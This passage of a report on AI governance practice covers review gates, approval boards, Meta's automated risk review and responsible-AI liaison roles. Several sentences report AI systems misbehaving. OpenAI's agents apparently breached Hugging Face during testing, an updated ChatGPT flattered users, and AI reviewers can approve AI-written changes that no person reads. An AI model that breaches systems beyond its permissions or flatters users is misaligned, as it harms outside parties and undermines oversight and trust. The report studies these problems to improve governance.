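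Engineers can't settle that question from the ticket alone, so governance staff should choose an interpretation, record their reasons and set a date to reconsider it. Developers then have something definite to build and are not to blame if the interpretation is wrong. Schrader and colleagues gave a medium rating to articles that remained ambiguous, and that rating creates no work for the development team. This spares developers the guesswork, but a real duty could be overlooked unless someone in governance keeps a list of the articles left out.

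### Templates that developers and compliance staff design together

A company can build the translation of rules into a form instead of translating each rule with each team. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Nokia Bell Labs did this for impact assessments, which set out whom an AI system could affect and how. The researchers first went through the AI Act, NIST's risk framework and ISO 42001 with two compliance experts to find the information an assessment needs. Then they showed drafts to 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts in separate 30-minute sessions, and revised the template after every few sessions. They stopped at the fifth version, when people were no longer raising important new problems.

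To test it, they filled in the template for an app that supports people in meetings, and compared the report with one structured like existing assessments. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts found that the new report was more complete and covered a broader range of effects. Participants rated both reports as highly adaptable to different uses and to readers in different roles, so joint design brought no clear advantage in adaptability. Some also wanted to use the template while designing a system, not only before its release.

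The participants judged a finished report, so the test does not show whether a busy team, like those Nahar and her colleagues observed, would fill in the template carefully or change a product because of it. The eight practitioners worked in industry research at the company where the researchers had produced the report, and only two of the people who helped design the template were engineers.

A joint template is most useful to a company with many similar projects, because experts from both sides settle the wording once for every team. A workshop takes more time per project (the startup's took 12 hours of participants' time, not counting preparation), but it can uncover details that no general form would cover, such as a planned debugging tool that could also meet a logging duty. A company could use the template for questions that every project shares and hold a short workshop when a system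 is new or a duty is unclear. If an answer describes future work, it should link to a ticket, because writing "we will monitor the system for bias" in a form does not assign the work to anyone.

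## Where to place reviews in the development cycle

Once a rule has an acceptance test, someone has to decide when to run the test and whether a failure stops the work. The strictest arrangement is a gate, a point in development that a project may not pass until it meets a stated condition. A company can put one large gate before launch, spread smaller ones across the project, have software check every change, or call in a reviewer only when the team changes something on an agreed list. It will usually need more than one of these, because each misses problems that another would catch.

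### One review before launch

A review just before launch covers the finished system, so it can catch faults that appear only when the parts work together. OpenAI suspected that such a fault made an updated version of ChatGPT flatter its users. A single review is also easy to organise, since the team prepares one set of documents and gets one answer.

The main weakness of a launch review is that it comes late, sometimes deliberately. In *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine*, Sondag, who leads data governance at the tax and accounting software company Intuit, compares it to a tollbooth at the end of a highway. She points out that product teams gain by presenting something so nearly finished that any change seems too expensive to demand. A launch review also misses changes made after launch, such as the retailer's higher refund limit.

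A single review before release is enough for a system that rarely changes and that the company can withdraw without lasting harm. For other systems, several reviews work better. The last reviewer then only has to check that customers will get the version earlier reviewers approved and that its parts work together as expected.

### Several smaller reviews

Casey Flores, in the IAPP article on dividing AI assessments among specialists, also spreads those assessments over the life of a system. A company that wants to buy an AI product includes questions about the AI in its request for proposals, and security and risk staff examine the chosen product before the company signs a contract. After the purchase, reviewers look at how the team will use the product and whether its use of data matches the company's privacy notice.

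At the retailer, reviews at each stage would have covered the supplier contract before 16 March and the payment connection before 30 March. The question about customers who write in a second language would have come up before the analysts labelled the test conversations. Addressing it then would have required adding one spreadsheet column instead of spending two weeks relabelling.

Flores concedes that this approach can slow approval and that the project lead may struggle to keep track of everyone's feedback. Five consecutive reviews that each wait four days in a queue add 20 days, even if each review takes only an hour. Flores proposes a governance council that decides the order of the reviews, gives the project lead a single set of instructions and sets a response time for each assessment.

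A council can become the bottleneck if it also approves every change. Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* presents a study of financial firms by Octopus Deploy, which makes software release tools. Firms that used a cross-department committee scored roughly 40–60% lower on software delivery than firms with a complex chain of approvals and no committee. The score measures how quickly software moves, so it doesn't show whether the committees prevented any harm. The likely reason for the delay is that requests have to wait for meetings. If a committee meets every two weeks, an average request waits a week before anyone discusses it. The council can avoid this by settling disagreements and setting procedures while named reviewers approve individual changes, in parallel where possible.

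Smaller reviews can also leave gaps. The privacy reviewer checks the data, the security reviewer checks the payment connection, and each assumes someone else is checking for fairness. The final reviewer will catch this only if they have the time and authority to reopen a question.

### Automated checks in the build pipeline

An automated check is a program that examines each change and stops it if a condition fails. At Intuit, Sondag's department turned its data rules into checks that run on the company's data platform. Before writing any code, a product team can find out from the platform whether it may access a dataset and for which purposes.

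Sondag writes that this "accelerated the review time for low-risk cases by 80%". The figure is the company's own, from an opinion piece, and she gives no baseline or method. If a review used to take ten days, it may now take two (80% less time) or about five and a half (80% more speed). The figure also covers only cases already classed as low-risk, and she doesn't report how many of those later caused trouble. Meta has built a similar system, described in *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026), which applies privacy controls at the point where software accesses data.

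Checks are useful mainly because they take almost no effort to repeat. As of September 2026, Anthropic merged more than 30,000 code changes a day, more than any governance department could read and up from about 2,500 in May, according to company figures quoted by Coelho (2026) in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*. At the retailer, a short program that checked the refund limit in the assistant's instructions against the approved limit would have stopped the change on 19 May.

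But a check covers only what somebody thought to write down. The program that guards the refund limit would do nothing if an engineer gave the assistant a new tool for issuing vouchers. Checks on data have a similar weakness when they rely on a description from the person who wants the data. If an engineer describes a program as "service improvement" but uses it to decide who gets a refund, the platform will allow it as long as that phrase is on the list of permitted purposes.

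Somebody also has to maintain the checks and deal with false alarms. A check that wrongly stops 2% of changes would interrupt a team with 60 changes a month about once a month, which is tolerable. At 30,000 changes a day, it would interrupt engineers 600 times a day. ISACA warns that developers will probably bypass controls that slow them down too much, so an unreliable check can leave a company worse off than a modest one that people keep using. A company may also have to rebuild its controls as the number of changes grows. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merged each month, and that the company responded by revising its testing, monitoring and capacity to restore earlier versions.

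### Reviews triggered by a change

A triggered review begins when the team changes something on an agreed list. This saves reviewers' time for questions that software can't settle. Governance staff and engineers first sort possible changes into risk tiers, which are classes of changes that receive the same depth of review. The retailer might need only three:

| Change to the refund assistant | Tier |
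|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in a reply template | Automated checks |
| New wording in the instructions, with no effect on refunds | Automated checks |
| New source of customer data | Short review |
| Higher refund limit, with a daily cap on the total paid out | Short review |
| New model version from the supplier | Full review, with the full test |
| New tool that acts without a human | Full review, with the full test |

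Each review trigger should be a change that an engineer can recognise without interpreting a policy, such as "any change to the refund limit". A trigger like "any significant change" leaves the decision to the person with the most to gain from calling the change minor. Specific triggers also let the build pipeline detect most of them by comparing files, so the review doesn't depend on someone remembering to ask for it.

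Teams can make a large change in small steps without triggering a review, even unintentionally. Suppose the retailer requires a review when the refund limit rises by more than 25%. Eight increases of 10% would raise the limit from €50 to €107, and none would trigger a review. The rule should compare each new version with the last one a person reviewed, instead of the last one released.

ISACA's article notes that companies often can't see when an outside supplier modifies a plug-in or tool that their agents use. It recommends that staff validate such tools in an internal registry before anyone uses them in a live product. If the agents may use only tools in the registry, an unreviewed tool can't reach customers. The company still has to pin each tool's version, or the supplier can change the tool after staff validate it.

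For frontier models, the trigger can be what the model is able to do. OpenAI's preparedness framework, in the version the company published in April 2025, covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards don't address. It gives four examples:

1. A frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to outside users.
2. An AI agent that substantially extends what such systems can do, including a significant agent for internal use only.
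3. A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
4. A small update that turns out to be much more capable than expected.

OpenAI's framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it defines a "High" level, at which OpenAI must have safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it also needs them during development. Automated tests come first, and a group of senior staff can ask for deeper work by experts if the results are worrying or unclear. Like the retailer's system, this one is tiered, so only some models go through the more resource-intensive tests.

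The second example matters because OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during testing, so a trigger tied to outside release would have come too late. But the list also relies on vague words such as "significant" and "substantially", which a company can hardly avoid when it doesn't know what its next model will be able to do. The fourth example is also hard to apply, because OpenAI can discover that a small update is unexpectedly capable only by testing it. Some tests therefore have to run on small updates even when no one expects a surprise.

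### DORA's research on approval boards

The best-known evidence about who should approve changes comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that Google bought in 2018. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) reports on a survey of almost 1,000 people, about half of them in North America. Respondents said how often their teams released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure that needed repair. DORA used the answers to sort teams into four groups, from low to elite performers.

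DORA then compared two ways of approving changes. In a heavyweight process, an outside body, such as a change advisory board, or a senior manager must approve significant changes. Respondents whose organisations did this were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes. It found support for the idea that more approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches fail more. In a clear process, people know the steps and are confident of getting an answer in time. Respondents who had one were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers.

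Only 12% of the sample were low performers. If half the respondents had heavyweight approval, the first ratio, 2.6, would mean that about 17% of them were low performers, compared with 7% of the rest. Most teams with heavyweight approval would still not be low performers.

Earlier DORA work reached similar conclusions. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which found that outside approval correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. It concluded that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". DORA's evidence on requiring approval only for high-risk changes is mixed. The study in *Accelerate* found no significant correlation between this practice and performance, according to *Chapter 7*, a set of online study notes on the book. The 2019 question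 was about approval of "significant changes", which is close to the same thing, and the result was worse.

DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends having a colleague on the team review each change, using automated tests to detect bad changes, and flagging high-risk changes early so that they get extra scrutiny. It warns against treating all changes equally. It would keep the board, but use it to coordinate teams, improve the process and decide trade-offs between business risk and launch dates.

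The newest findings concern AI tools more than approvals. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) drew on a 2025 survey of about 5,000 people and more than 100 hours of interviews, according to TechTarget. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI use was now associated with somewhat faster delivery, but still with less stable delivery. It attributes the instability to an increase in changes where automated testing, version control and feedback are weak. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, similarly describes higher output "at the cost of stability if your foundation isn't solid". These findings support investing in automated checks before the number of changes rises.

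*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that there will be no 2026 edition because DORA wants to move faster than an annual survey allows and to do more observational research. The last survey is already dated, since 61% of the developers in it had never interacted with an AI agent, as technology journalist Jennifer Riggins points out in Coelho's interview. When DORA advises relying on review by a colleague, it also assumes that the colleague is a person. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that since September 2026, GitHub's AI assistant Copilot has been able to approve pull requests as well as comment on them. If one AI system writes a change and another approves it, a company may satisfy a rule that nobody approves their own work even though no person has read the change.

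### Whether DORA's results apply to AI risk

DORA's results are correlations, and they could appear even if approval boards did no damage. DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases, which would make boards more common at companies that already had problems. The survey also mainly reached people who wait for approvals, since most respondents were engineers, operations staff or managers, and about 1% worked in information security.

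Two of the four measures are about speed, so a board set up to delay risky changes will lower a team's score whenever it does so. The measure of failed changes counts degraded service and outages, so it leaves out most of what AI governance staff worry about, as do the quality measures that He and colleagues used.

AI models differ most from ordinary software in their potential for rare, severe failures. A one-in-ten failure rate may be acceptable for website changes that engineers can quickly reverse, but not for publishing a model that could help people build weapons. A survey of typical failure rates is almost no help with such decisions, which may justify a slow review by outsiders.

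DORA argues that boards miss errors because people so far from a change may not understand its implications, and this part of its argument does apply to AI reviews. It fits the hypothesis that reviewers do better when they understand the technical work, but DORA didn't compare informed boards with uninformed ones. Its results are a good reason to prefer a colleague's review and automated tests to a board for routine changes that a team can reverse, but they give little support for removing outside review from a frontier model or from a tool that makes irreversible decisions about customers.

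### Meta's automated risk review

Meta has gone further in automating reviews than most companies have publicly described. Until 2025, people did almost all the reviews of whether new features on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could violate privacy, harm minors or spread false content, and teams couldn't release a feature widely until the reviewers agreed. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the American public broadcaster NPR that internal documents showed a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

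In the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. According to the documents, the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

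Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges them on how quickly they launch and not mainly on privacy. He had seen earlier self-assessments become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", although he thought some automation could help. An anonymous former executive expected more launches with less opposition, and therefore more harm. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable, arguing that people can do only so much in a given time, so a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, with human checks on it.

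Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits automated decisions on projects that nobody reviews. In an interview reported in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, called NPR's account a mischaracterisation and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them, while problems that the software flags or the rules don't cover go to a person.

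Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two accounts differ mainly in what they call the procedure. If a person wrote the rule and software applied it, Meta can truthfully say that people are in control, even though its critics are right that nobody examined the project. The safety of the arrangement depends largely on the questionnaire. At the retailer, the team wrote "not applicable" under fairness, and nothing in that answer would have caused an automated system to flag it. "Low-risk" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the new process covers youth protection and AI governance from the start, and someone has to decide which projects in those areas are low-risk.

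In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, attributed the cuts to the change from manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process. Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026) that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". AI fills in documents, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does a first pass and experts check its accuracy, though Protti doesn't specify whether they check every case or a sample.

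Finding problems while engineers write the code is an advantage over a review at the end, and software is probably more consistent than dozens of tired reviewers. But Protti offers only his word that the results are "clear". Neither he nor the critics provide the share of audited automated decisions that turned out to be wrong, and some of the critics were defending work that they or their colleagues did. Even a small error rate would matter. If Meta conducted 20,000 reviews a year, automated 90% of them and got 1% of those wrong, 180 projects would launch with the wrong safeguards.

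### A capacity calculation

Suppose a smaller company is choosing its tiers. Its technical teams make 60 changes a month that fall under the AI policy, and its governance staff have time for 20 full reviews. If the staff try to review every change fully, the backlog grows by 40 a month.

The company therefore sorts the changes into three tiers, with a short review taking a quarter as long as a full one:

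| Tier | Changes a month | Full-review equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks only | 42 | 0 |
| Short review | 12 | 3 |
| Full review | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 9 |

The load falls from 60 to 9, and the backlog can shrink. But suppose 5% of the changes in the automated group belong in a higher tier because of risks the automated checks don't test for. About two risky changes a month, or 25 a year, would then reach users undetected.

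The company might audit a random 10% of the automated group, or about four changes a month. Each risky change would have a one in ten chance of being audited. In a month with two risky changes, the company would miss both 81% of the time, and over a year it would find two or three of the 25 risky changes on average. If the audit takes place after release, customers will already have used the risky changes it finds.

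A small random audit is therefore a weak safeguard. It is more useful for estimating how often the company puts changes in the wrong tier, though even that takes time. After three months and 12 audited changes, there is still a 54% chance that the audit has found no misplaced changes. After a year and about 50 audited changes, the chance is 8%.

The tiers leave time for 11 more full reviews a month. If a manager responded by halving the governance team, the team would have almost no room for its workload to grow. If AI tools doubled the number of changes, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, the monthly review load would rise to 18 and the number of unseen risky changes to about four a month.

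Reviewers could use the spare time to fully review 11 of the 42 automated changes, which would catch about a quarter of the risky ones, or to give all 42 a short review, which would take as long as 10.5 full reviews. Short reviews would be better if they caught more than about a quarter of the risky changes. This seems likely, because a reviewer often needs only a few minutes to see that a change affects payments or personal data. But short reviews would bring the total load to the equivalent of 19.5 full reviews, against a capacity of 20. One month with two extra full reviews would start a new backlog, and teams would again have to wait for reviews of changes that nobody thinks are risky.

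A mix of random and targeted review is probably best. The reviewers could fully examine the four randomly chosen changes and briefly review the dozen automated changes that come closest to a trigger, such as edits to instructions about money. Together these take about as much work as seven full reviews. The random sample has to stay because reviewers who look only where they expect trouble won't find out when their expectations are wrong.

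That leaves time for almost four full reviews a month, which covers busy periods and early conversations with teams about planned changes. The best use of this time may be to rewrite the triggers. Whenever a reviewer finds a change in the wrong tier, someone should work out which question or file comparison would have caught it and add that to the automated checks. If this cut the share of misplaced changes from 5% to 2.5%, it would keep about one risky change a month from passing unseen, five times as many as the random audit catches.

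## Roles and routines that connect the two groups

Improving a review trigger takes knowledge from both groups. Governance staff know why the company wants to review refund limits, and an engineer knows which file contains the limit. Somebody has to combine this knowledge, and the early research found that this person was often a volunteer.

### The volunteers who connected the groups

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews held in late 2019 with 26 people whose work at 19 organisations included responsible AI. Eleven did this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers struggled to describe it in their performance reviews. The interviewees said several things helped, including specialists who work within or across product groups, checks built into the normal workflow, and a way to take concerns to management.

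The researchers then held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to stop a project without being overruled. These are suggestions from experienced people, and nobody in the study tested whether organisations that follow them build safer products. The workshop also attracted people who already cared about the subject.

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues studied the daily work of people in these roles in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023). They spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers, engineers and product managers. Seventeen gave interviews of about an hour, 12 joined one of five small workshops, and six did both.

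Much of the work participants described was bridging, which means translating between roles so that each can act on what the other knows. One product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations, where engineers and product staff reviewed the model's false alarms and missed cases. The same manager annotated the company's fairness guidelines with examples from the team's own product. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations.

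Participants also used piggybacking, attaching a governance task to a process the team already follows. One data scientist had written a fairness checklist that the company rejected several times. But every product team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launch, so the data scientist's team got the privacy staff to add fairness questions to the assessment. Nobody had to persuade product teams to fill in a new form, and people from other teams began asking how they could work on fairness.

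Some participants also made use of engineers' respect for numbers. The product manager who ran the joint evaluations scored models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those without any fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores".

The participants feared that these tactics would distort the goal. Another product manager, who used fairness scores when talking to data scientists, admitted that the scores were often inaccurate stand-ins for the harm to users and lost much of the nuance. The people who had used privacy forms eventually wanted a separate fairness assessment with its own staff and funding. A separate assessment would also have a practical benefit, since a privacy reviewer may not know whether an answer about fairness is a good one. Using privacy reviews for fairness also requires a strong privacy process, and everyone who had done it worked at a company with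 at least 25,000 employees.

Much of the work was unpaid, or at least unrecognised. A machine-learning engineer at a small consultancy used her spare time to write an introduction to AI fairness, which became standard material for new employees. Keeping it current sometimes took several major revisions in a week. Most participants' organisations did not count fairness work in annual evaluations, and colleagues often expected it to be finished after one session. When a designer scheduled a second workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer from the first.

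All 23 participants had chosen to work on fairness and described their own efforts. The study is therefore a good source of tactics, but it can't show which tactics made a product fairer.

### Persuading without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that AI ethics staff at large technology and consulting firms relied heavily on personal charm. The researchers interviewed 25 people, including four who worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. Colleagues were mostly friendly about ethics, but the ethics staff usually had no power to require changes and no budget to pay for them.

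They compensated with diplomacy. One found out who had the most influence in each team and made sure that person was there when he presented his results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, could undo this effort by breaking up the relationships it relied on.

The personal risk came from having to deliver bad news without the seniority to act on it. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, and he had no protection if he did. Promotions depended on launches and business metrics, so colleagues who listened to him also took a risk. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

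These interviews support the rival hypothesis that governance staff mainly lack authority. The interviewees had studied the teams closely and learned their jargon, but a product manager could still tell them there was no time. A few worked at companies that required impact assessments and committee approval for sensitive uses, and they generally liked these procedures.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined to be interviewed because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, which weakens the sample. Those people might have described better experiences or much worse ones. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at big technology firms about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

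### What has changed since

According to the 161-study review by Deng and colleagues, studies from 2023 onwards describe more formal arrangements. Companies have created posts such as responsible-AI engineer, designer and policy analyst, and some have established procedures for fairness testing. Designers and programme managers often coordinate work between roles.

Part of this trend could come from researchers recruiting different people. Better evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought AI ethics had become more important.

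The new posts have not ended the staff shortages, and the review links burnout to extra work people take on outside their formal roles. Design and policy posts are often insecure. A company that creates a liaison role therefore has to decide who will do the work when the first person leaves.

### Comparing the arrangements

A company can connect the groups through people, meetings or documents. The times below are rough planning figures, not research findings.

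| Arrangement | Time needed | Authority | Usual way it decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance officer placed in a technical team | One to five days a week | Whatever the company delegates, such as approval of routine changes | The officer starts doing the team's other work, or a reorganisation moves the team |
| Champion inside the team | Half a day a week | Persuasion, unless the company adds a right to pause work | The champion burns out or leaves, and nobody takes over |
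| Temporary exchange | Four to eight weeks, full-time | None beyond the visitor's usual role | A deadline calls the visitor back, or the system changes and their knowledge goes out of date |
| Joint planning | An hour every two weeks | That of the manager who sets priorities | Governance staff keep attending but stop speaking |
| Incident review | Two or three hours per incident, plus repairs | High while people remember the incident | People fear blame, or nobody finishes the repairs |
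| Shared documents | A few hours per release | None, unless a release depends on them | Nobody updates them |

Placing a governance officer in a technical team gives the earliest warning, because the officer hears about a new supplier before anyone signs the contract. But it is expensive, and a company with four officers and 20 technical teams could give each team an officer for only one day a week. The company would do better to place its officers with the few teams whose systems could do serious harm. An officer who works with the same engineers every day may come to share their aims, so someone outside the team should make the most important decisions.

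A champion is a member of the technical team who volunteers or is appointed to promote responsible-AI work there. Champions already know the code and the people, so they can notice, for example, that a planned edit will change a refund limit. Twenty champions who each spend half a day a week on this work cost as much as two full-time employees, though this is easy to overlook because their salaries are in the engineering budget. If the company doesn't reduce their other duties by half a day, it is relying on the kind of volunteering that Rakova and Deng found.

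Champions also need a deputy and a named governance officer they can pass problems to. Otherwise a junior engineer may have to tell her own manager that the launch should wait.

In an exchange, a reviewer joins a technical team for a few weeks, or an engineer joins the governance staff. The case for exchanges is mostly common sense, since it is easier to learn how long a test takes by running one than by reading about it. The visitor should do real work. A visiting reviewer could help label test conversations, and a visiting engineer could rewrite the vaguest question on the review form. The engineer shouldn't review their own team's projects, because they will soon return to that team.

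Joint planning takes little effort and happens early enough to affect the schedule. But governance staff achieve very little just by attending, as they found at the project meetings described in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. A fixed question helps, such as "Which of these planned changes is on the trigger list?" The manager can then add the review and the hours it needs to the plan.

Incident reviews are useful because both groups have to explain the same event. After a wrong refund, the engineer knows which version was running and the governance officer knows what the approval covered. Deng and colleagues note that AI development lacks the structured incident reviews of safety-critical industries. Companies can review near misses too, rather than waiting until a customer is harmed. Every repair needs an owner and a due date, and the group should check at its next meeting whether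 the owner has finished it.

Shared documents help people who were not at the meeting, including those who join the company later. They work best as a supplement to the other arrangements, since a glossary can explain a fairness measure, but it takes a person to notice that a team has chosen the wrong one. Each document should have one named editor from each group.

Small companies can manage with fewer of these roles and routines. A ten-person startup doesn't need a network of champions, but it can put the trigger question on its planning agenda and review every serious incident.

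### Microsoft's governance community

Microsoft uses "responsible AI champion" as a role title, according to Nahar and her colleagues. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) calls the wider network the Responsible AI Governance Community, which supports product groups, business functions and customers. A council led by Microsoft's president and chief technology officer holds quarterly oversight meetings. Product teams therefore have a route to people who can stop a launch, which the ethics staff in the earlier interviews often lacked.

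The company combines several of the arrangements in the table. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams, including engineers, researchers, and policy and security staff, helped rewrite its internal rules for AI. Policy, engineering and research staff jointly maintain the guidance that turns those rules into engineering tasks. The company has also written incident playbooks on 13 topics that involve several departments.

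Microsoft gives extra review to a category of cases it calls Sensitive Uses. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it supported more than 450 of these reviews, about 30% of which came from community members who build custom systems for customers. The network evidently brought reviewers roughly 135 cases in a year, or two to three a week, from people who work close to the customer and might otherwise have had no reason to contact a central office.

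Microsoft wrote this account of its own programme, and the number of reviews doesn't show how many changed a product. A company that copies the network should also record what share of referred cases led to a change, how many cases reviewers learned of too late, and how much time champions spent on the work. If a team has referred nothing for a year, someone should check whether its projects are harmless or its champion has left.

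### How to run a journey-mapping session

Journey mapping, a technique from user research, can help a company find out where it needs a liaison. People write down each phase of a project and who takes part in it. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues used journey mapping in the last three of their workshops, after noticing in the first two that participants needed more room to describe how they would like to work together.

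Before the session, each participant watched a short tutorial video and filled in a map of their own team's development process. For each phase they listed:

1. the work they did on fairness;
2. the roles that took part, and the roles they wished were more involved;
3. the documents and tools they used, and the ones they lacked;
4. what worked well and what caused trouble.

The researchers put all the maps on a shared online whiteboard. In the first 30 minutes, participants presented their maps to each other. They spent the next 30 minutes building one "ideal" map together from a template. Each group had only two or three people, from different companies, so an hour was enough.

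Inside a company, the participants should map the same recent project, separately at first. If they work together from the start, the governance officer may simply accept the engineer's version of when the review began. Differences between the maps are often the most useful result. For the refund assistant, part of the combined map might look like this:

| Phase | Who took part | Who was missing | What caused trouble | Ideal version |
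|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | Product manager, purchasing | Governance officer | The contract was signed before anyone asked about the data | Purchasing invites the officer before negotiations |
| Labelling test conversations | Analysts | Customer service staff | Nobody recorded customers' language | A customer service agent checks the labels before work starts |
| Raising the refund limit | One engineer | Reviewer | The engineer thought the approval covered it | The team's champion checks planned edits against the trigger list |

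A company should allow 90 minutes for the exercise, with five or six people and a discussion leader who is not the project's manager. The group should then turn the last column into calendar invitations, tickets and named duties. The company can repeat the exercise after six months to see whether the missing people now take part. The researchers used the maps to get people talking and did not test whether mapping improved anyone's work.

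### Reaching people who are not champions

Most participants in the early studies already cared about responsible AI. Nahar and her colleagues wanted to know how to engage everyone else, so after observing the indifferent data scientists described earlier, they ran an experiment with 29 practitioners. Their adverts mentioned evaluating machine-learning models in general, because mentioning responsible AI would have attracted enthusiasts. They also screened out applicants with a strong interest in the subject, although five champions still got through.

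Each participant worked on two sections of Microsoft's impact-assessment form, listing who their own project might harm and how. Everyone did the first section without help. For the second, each participant saw either ordinary stories of harm or what the researchers call "sticky" stories, assigned at random.

A language model wrote both kinds of story about the participant's own system. The ordinary stories came from one simple instruction and tended to be generic. For the sticky stories, software took the model through eight steps, including looking for people a developer might overlook, rewriting predictable plots and choosing the most severe results. In one example, a maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and postpones its repairs. The lift then breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

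| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The researchers write in their introduction that sticky stories led people to spend ten times more time identifying harms. By their own averages, these people spent only twice as long as the other group and about three times as long as they had spent on the first section. The researchers' figure of five times as many new categories is closer to their data, which show about 4.5 times as many, or roughly one extra category per person.

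The effect is still large for two short stories. One participant, who worked on code generation, had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to his field and listed no harms in the first section. After reading the sticky stories, he called one scenario implausible but then recognised that a model could perform worse on code written by people who don't use English. The champions did about equally well with either kind of story.

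Time is an imperfect measure of thought because participants could ask for up to three more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five. The groups also differed before they saw any stories, though the difference in time remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Nobody checked how likely the listed harms were, so a longer list could include far-fetched ones. Participants were also thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which could have made them more thorough than they would be alone.

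There is very little evidence about later behaviour. Two months afterwards, the researchers emailed the 25 participants for whom enough time had passed, and nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group reported changes such as stricter labelling or more diverse data collection. Of the three from the other group, one had changed nothing, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans but had not acted on them. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply. The researchers did not inspect any products, so the experiment can't show that the stories made any product safer.

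A governance officer could open a planning meeting with one such story, as long as everyone knows it is invented. The team should then decide whether the harm could happen in its system and which test would detect it. If every meeting used a story, people might tire of them, as the data scientists already had of news reports about biased algorithms.

### What each role should learn

The champions and officers in these arrangements need training, and so do the people they work with. Deng and colleagues recommend recurring training for each role instead of a single course for new employees. A company could divide it like this:

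| Role | What to learn | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, legal and compliance staff | How to trace a test result to a version, and how to write a rule that someone can test | Reviewing a past release with an engineer |
| Engineers and data scientists | What each fairness and privacy measure means, which changes need review, and how to explain results to other roles | Mentoring and exercises on their own system |
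| Product managers | How much time and data the tests require | Planning a real project with an engineer and a reviewer |
| Champions | How to lead a discussion and when to pass a problem on | Regular meetings with other champions |
| Executives | What risk they accept when they grant an exception | A one-hour exercise based on a past exception |

Most of these forms use real work because people need to apply what they learn to a particular system. The review describes a 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues in which practitioners learned about responsible AI on the job, through mentors, colleagues and communities of practice. Formal courses are better for material that should be the same for everyone, such as a new legal duty.

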